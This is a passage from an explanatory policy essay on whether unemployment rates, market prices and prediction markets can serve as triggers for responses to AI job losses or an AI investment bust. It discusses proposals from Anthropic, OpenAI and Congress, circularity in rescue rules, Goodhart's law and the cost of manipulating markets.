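With s at 0.8, the index is 0.32 if the two areas are unrelated and 0.64 if they move together perfectly. The European Central Bank treats correlation as part of the danger, since banks that lose money on bonds, shares and currencies at the same time cannot make up the losses elsewhere. For an analyst trying to average out errors, perfect correlation is a drawback because the second area adds no new information. The bank's approach therefore makes sense for measuring how much damage a bust is doing, but less for predicting one. The index mostly registers stress that has already begun, and it does not separate AI from other causes.

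When central banks discuss AI specifically, they rely mainly on judgement. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* considers share valuations, AI companies' borrowing and the behaviour of AI agents together, but does not use a formula to combine them into one number. The IMF combines its assumptions in a scenario without estimating how likely that scenario is. If Nvidia's shares fall because of a resignation, a committee can recognise the cause and give the fall less weight, which a fixed rule cannot do.

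Judgement is much harder to test. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that technology companies focused on AI looked expensive. In 2026, chip shares rose steeply and then lost much, but not all, of the gain. The warning set no threshold or deadline, so it could count as a false alarm, an early success or a prediction that has yet to come true.

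## Whether an indicator still works once decisions depend on it

A government can write an indicator into law, so that benefits or taxes change automatically when it reaches a preset level. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and members of Congress proposed several such triggers for job losses. Triggers save time in a crisis, but they give investors and companies a reason to react to the rule, which can make the indicator less reliable.

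### The case for and against automatic triggers

The main argument for a trigger is speed. Since 1970, an American programme has extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours strengthening unemployment insurance over inventing schemes for AI, because unemployment insurance already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock.

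A trigger also commits a government in advance. Once millions of people have lost their jobs, an AI company facing a new tax has a strong incentive to lobby for delay, and legislators may argue for months about whether AI is to blame. If the law already specifies when the tax rises, the company has to get the law changed to delay it.

The argument for judgement over a fixed rule is that an indicator can fail in ways the rule's writers did not foresee. The 2025 government shutdown prevented the October household survey, so a trigger that needed that month's unemployment rate could not have been evaluated. A rule that supported chip makers after a 40% drawdown would have taken effect on 20 November 2026, one trading day before Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brought the drawdown back below 40%.

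Even an accurate indicator may not be enough to choose the right response. Unemployment of 10%, for example, could reflect a temporary shock or a permanent fall in demand for human labour. Anthropic warns that some measures that suit a temporary shock could do harm if the fall is permanent, because they strengthen the link between income and employment.

### Proposed triggers for AI job losses

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds." According to Quartz, the extra support would wind down automatically as the labour market recovered. Anthropic's framework is more specific. It has three levels of response and uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger."

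In Congress, Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies to fund job creation. The tax would apply to either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of data that AI models process), whichever raised more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would extend unemployment benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The Senate's earlier *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* has a similar trigger but is not specific to AI. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would have employers estimate what share of their layoffs is due to AI (congress.wiki, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*).

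| Proposal | Measure | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Displacement caused by AI | None in the summary | More cash, training and wage insurance |
| Anthropic | National unemployment rate | About 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks | Preparation, then longer benefits, then new ways to share income |
| Casar bill | National unemployment rate | Above 5% | Tax rises from 2% of token value or 3% of revenue |
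| Wyden bill | Unemployment rate | 8.5% | Benefits for 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 now |
| 2025 Senate bill | State unemployment rate, three-month average | 5.5% | Extended benefits begin |
| PREPARE Act | Share of layoffs due to AI | None | Data collection only |

The higher levels are far above the unemployment rate in October 2026, which was 4.1%. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if each of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counts as missing had left someone unemployed, the rate would be only 5.0%. Reaching 8.5% would take about 7.5 million more unemployed people. Wyden's extension would therefore do nothing about losses on the scale that economists are now debating.

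Anthropic's top level is also ambiguous. The highest monthly unemployment rate in modern records is 14.8%, in April 2020, but estimates for the Great Depression reach about 25%, a difference of about 17 million people. The middle level matters more for AI companies. If disruption reached it, Anthropic would support rules to manage how fast firms displace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm.

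The official unemployment rate can fall because people give up looking for work. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of Casar's bill, reports that the tax would follow a broader measure, U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. Imagine a labour force of 160 million with 8 million unemployed, so that both rates are 5.0%. If 1 million of the unemployed lose hope, the rates become

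Official rate: 7 / 159 = 4.4%

U-4: (7 + 1) / (159 + 1) = 5.0%

U-4 is the better choice if AI makes some people's skills permanently worthless, since many of them may stop searching.

Neither rate shows why people lost their jobs. This is an advantage for unemployment benefits, because workers need the money whatever the cause, but a weakness for a tax on AI companies. If an AI investment bust led to a recession, unemployment would rise and the tax rate would rise with it, just as the companies were running out of money. According to PRIA, the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but the tax would then depend on officials' judgement again.

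### A rescue rule that hides the trouble

Triggers based on market prices have a further problem, because prices depend on what investors expect the government to do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses the same problem for bank supervisors, company directors and others who act on share prices.

Suppose that a bank's shares are worth 100 if it is sound and 60 if it is troubled. Investors know which it is, but the government doesn't. The government will rescue the bank if the price falls below 80, and a rescue adds 30 to its value. A sound bank trades at 100 and gets no rescue. For a troubled bank, there are two possibilities:

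- If the price is below 80, the government rescues the bank, which is then worth 60 + 30 = 90. Investors would buy at any lower price, so the price cannot stay below 80.
- If the price is 80 or more, there is no rescue and the bank is worth only 60. Investors would sell, so the price cannot stay there either.

No price is consistent with the bank being in trouble. Investors who expect a rescue will pay up to 90, but at 90 the government sees no reason to act. Expecting a rescue therefore prevents the low price that was supposed to trigger it.

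Raising the trigger to 95 would solve the problem in this example, because the troubled bank would trade at 90, the government would rescue it, and 90 would be the correct price. But another bank might be worth 90 without help and trade at the same price, so the government would need inspectors who could at least tell a bank worth 60 from one worth 90. Bond and colleagues therefore describe market information and the decision-maker's own information as complementary. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott found that supervisors can rely on prices only if their own information is not much worse than the market's.

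Traders may also choose not to trade on bad news. If most investors think the bank is equally likely to be sound or troubled, and expect no rescue, it trades at 80. A trader who discovers that it is troubled could sell short at 80 and make 20 when the truth came out. But if the sale pushed the price below 80 and prompted a rescue, the bank would be worth 90 and the trader would lose 10. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that a government that learns from prices can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know.

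A later version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, argues that governments should limit transparency in some respects. This conflicts with the case for automatic triggers, because a government cannot publicly commit to a trigger level that it keeps secret.

A promise to support AI companies if chip shares halved would have the same effect. Investors would pay more for the shares because of the promise, so the industry's problems could become much worse before the shares fell by half. Banking gives some reason to worry about this. American regulators had relied on short-term creditors to restrain banks since the late 1980s, but Min (2015) points out in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* that this did not prevent risk from building up before the financial crisis. Creditors may have expected rescues, or they may have misjudged the danger.

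### Policies that follow forecasts

Central banks face a similar circularity if they base interest rates on other people's inflation forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 2% target and forecasters can see that inflation will reach 3% unless it raises rates. If they forecast 3%, the bank raises rates, inflation comes in at 2% and the forecast is wrong. If they forecast 2%, the bank does nothing and inflation reaches 3%, so that forecast is wrong too.

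Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strictly targeting private forecasts typically leaves no consistent set of expectations. More general rules based on forecasts can have the opposite problem, where several outcomes are consistent and nothing determines which one occurs. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

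The same reasoning applies to a prediction-market contract on an AI accident. Suppose the chance of an accident is 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it restricts the most powerful models, and that it will impose the restrictions if the price reaches 10 cents. At 10 cents or more, the restrictions make the contract worth 5 cents. Below 10 cents there are no restrictions, and the contract is worth 30 cents. (These figures ignore the extra value of money after a disaster.)

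The exchange could try to measure how likely an accident would be without restrictions by cancelling every trade if the government acts. But the government would act whenever the final price was 10 cents or more, so a final price of 30 cents would cancel every trade, and traders would lose nothing if that price was wrong. Traders would have money at stake at high prices only if the government sometimes did nothing despite them, which would be hard to defend if the accident could be a catastrophe.

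Job counts mostly avoid this circularity. The unemployment rate does not fall merely because people expect the government to help them.

### Goodhart's law

When rewards or penalties depend on a number, people find ways to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. The bank example is different because nobody in it does anything dishonest or tries to influence the government.

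Casar's bill tries to guard against this by charging companies the higher of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell and 3% of their AI revenue. In an interview carried by TaxProf Blog, Casar said this would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. For example, a company that sells tokens worth $15 billion and has AI revenue of $8 billion would owe $300 million, based on its tokens. If it redefined tokens so that their recorded value fell to $5 billion, a tax on tokens alone would drop to $100 million, but under the bill the company would still owe $240 million, based on its revenue.

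Employers' estimates of how many layoffs are due to AI would be much easier to distort. They are already unreliable, and employers would have more reason to misreport them if money depended on the answer. A company might blame weak demand to avoid a tax, or blame AI so that its former staff qualified for extra support. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* gives another reason not to tie help to a particular cause. It compares OpenAI's idea of support for industry-specific displacement with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme whose restrictive rules limited which workers hurt by foreign trade could get help.

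The national unemployment rate is a safer trigger in this respect, because hardly any employer is large enough to move it noticeably.

### The cost of moving a thin contract

A manipulator trades, usually at a loss, to change a price that someone will use to make a decision. This is worthwhile if the decision is worth more to the manipulator than the loss. In June 2026, the "AI bubble burst" contract stood at 20.4 cents with about $15,000 available for trading, which gives a rough idea of the cost of manipulation.

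Suppose a government had promised to support AI companies if the price reached 50 cents. Someone who wanted that support might spend $15,000 on "yes" shares at an average price of 35 cents. If the shares were really worth 20.4 cents, the expected loss would be

$15,000 × (1 − 0.204 / 0.35) ≈ $6,300

The real cost could be lower, since the $15,000 probably included offers on both sides of the market, or higher if other traders sold as the price rose. But people traded less than $100,000 of the contract between mid-May and late August, or under $1,000 a day. Even if the manipulator had to repeat the whole purchase every day for 30 days, the expected loss would be about $190,000. A data-centre builder with $10 billion of debt would save $100 million a year if government support cut its interest rate by one percentage point.

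A manipulator's losses are other traders' profits, so a famous contract that decided policy could plausibly attract far more money than this one. Even then, traders might not correct the price in time. On Manifold, the effects of random bets were still visible after 60 days. A chip index would be much more expensive to manipulate.

### Safer ways to use a trigger

Requiring several kinds of data makes both manipulation and gaming harder. Anthropic recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income alongside unemployment, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. For an investment bust, adding a second market price would do little to reduce circularity, because an expected rescue would hold up both share and bond prices. It would be better to add revenue from customers outside the industry.

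A published rule with human review can keep much of the speed of an automatic one. Longer benefits could begin as soon as unemployment reached the chosen level, and officials could stop them only by publishing a reason within two weeks. A data error or a temporary shutdown would then do little damage, and anyone who wanted to delay the help would have to justify the delay publicly. The risk is that companies would lobby the reviewers instead of the legislature.

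For market prices, it is often better to have the trigger start an inquiry instead of a rescue. Return to the troubled bank, and suppose investors think an inquiry has a 50% chance of ending in a rescue. The bank is then worth

60 + 0.5 × 30 = 75

A price of 75 is below 80, so the inquiry begins and 75 is the right price. The price still works as a warning as long as the chance of a rescue is less than two thirds. At two thirds, the price would reach 80. But investors must believe that the government might refuse a rescue, which is difficult if the bank or AI company is so large that its failure would hurt everyone.

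An inquiry also costs much less than a rescue or a new tax, which justifies a more sensitive trigger. Manipulators would have less to gain from triggering an inquiry, because investigators would look at more than the price.

Two proposals would lay some of the groundwork for such inquiries. The AI Workforce Impact Study Act, which the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) announced in June, would have the Government Accountability Office study the jobs that AI creates, changes or eliminates. Anthropic proposes a small permanent government unit to track AI's effects in each sector and flag early signs of trouble. The employment gap among young workers in ADP's payroll data is too uncertain to justify a new tax, but it would be a good reason for such a unit to ask employers why they were hiring fewer beginners.
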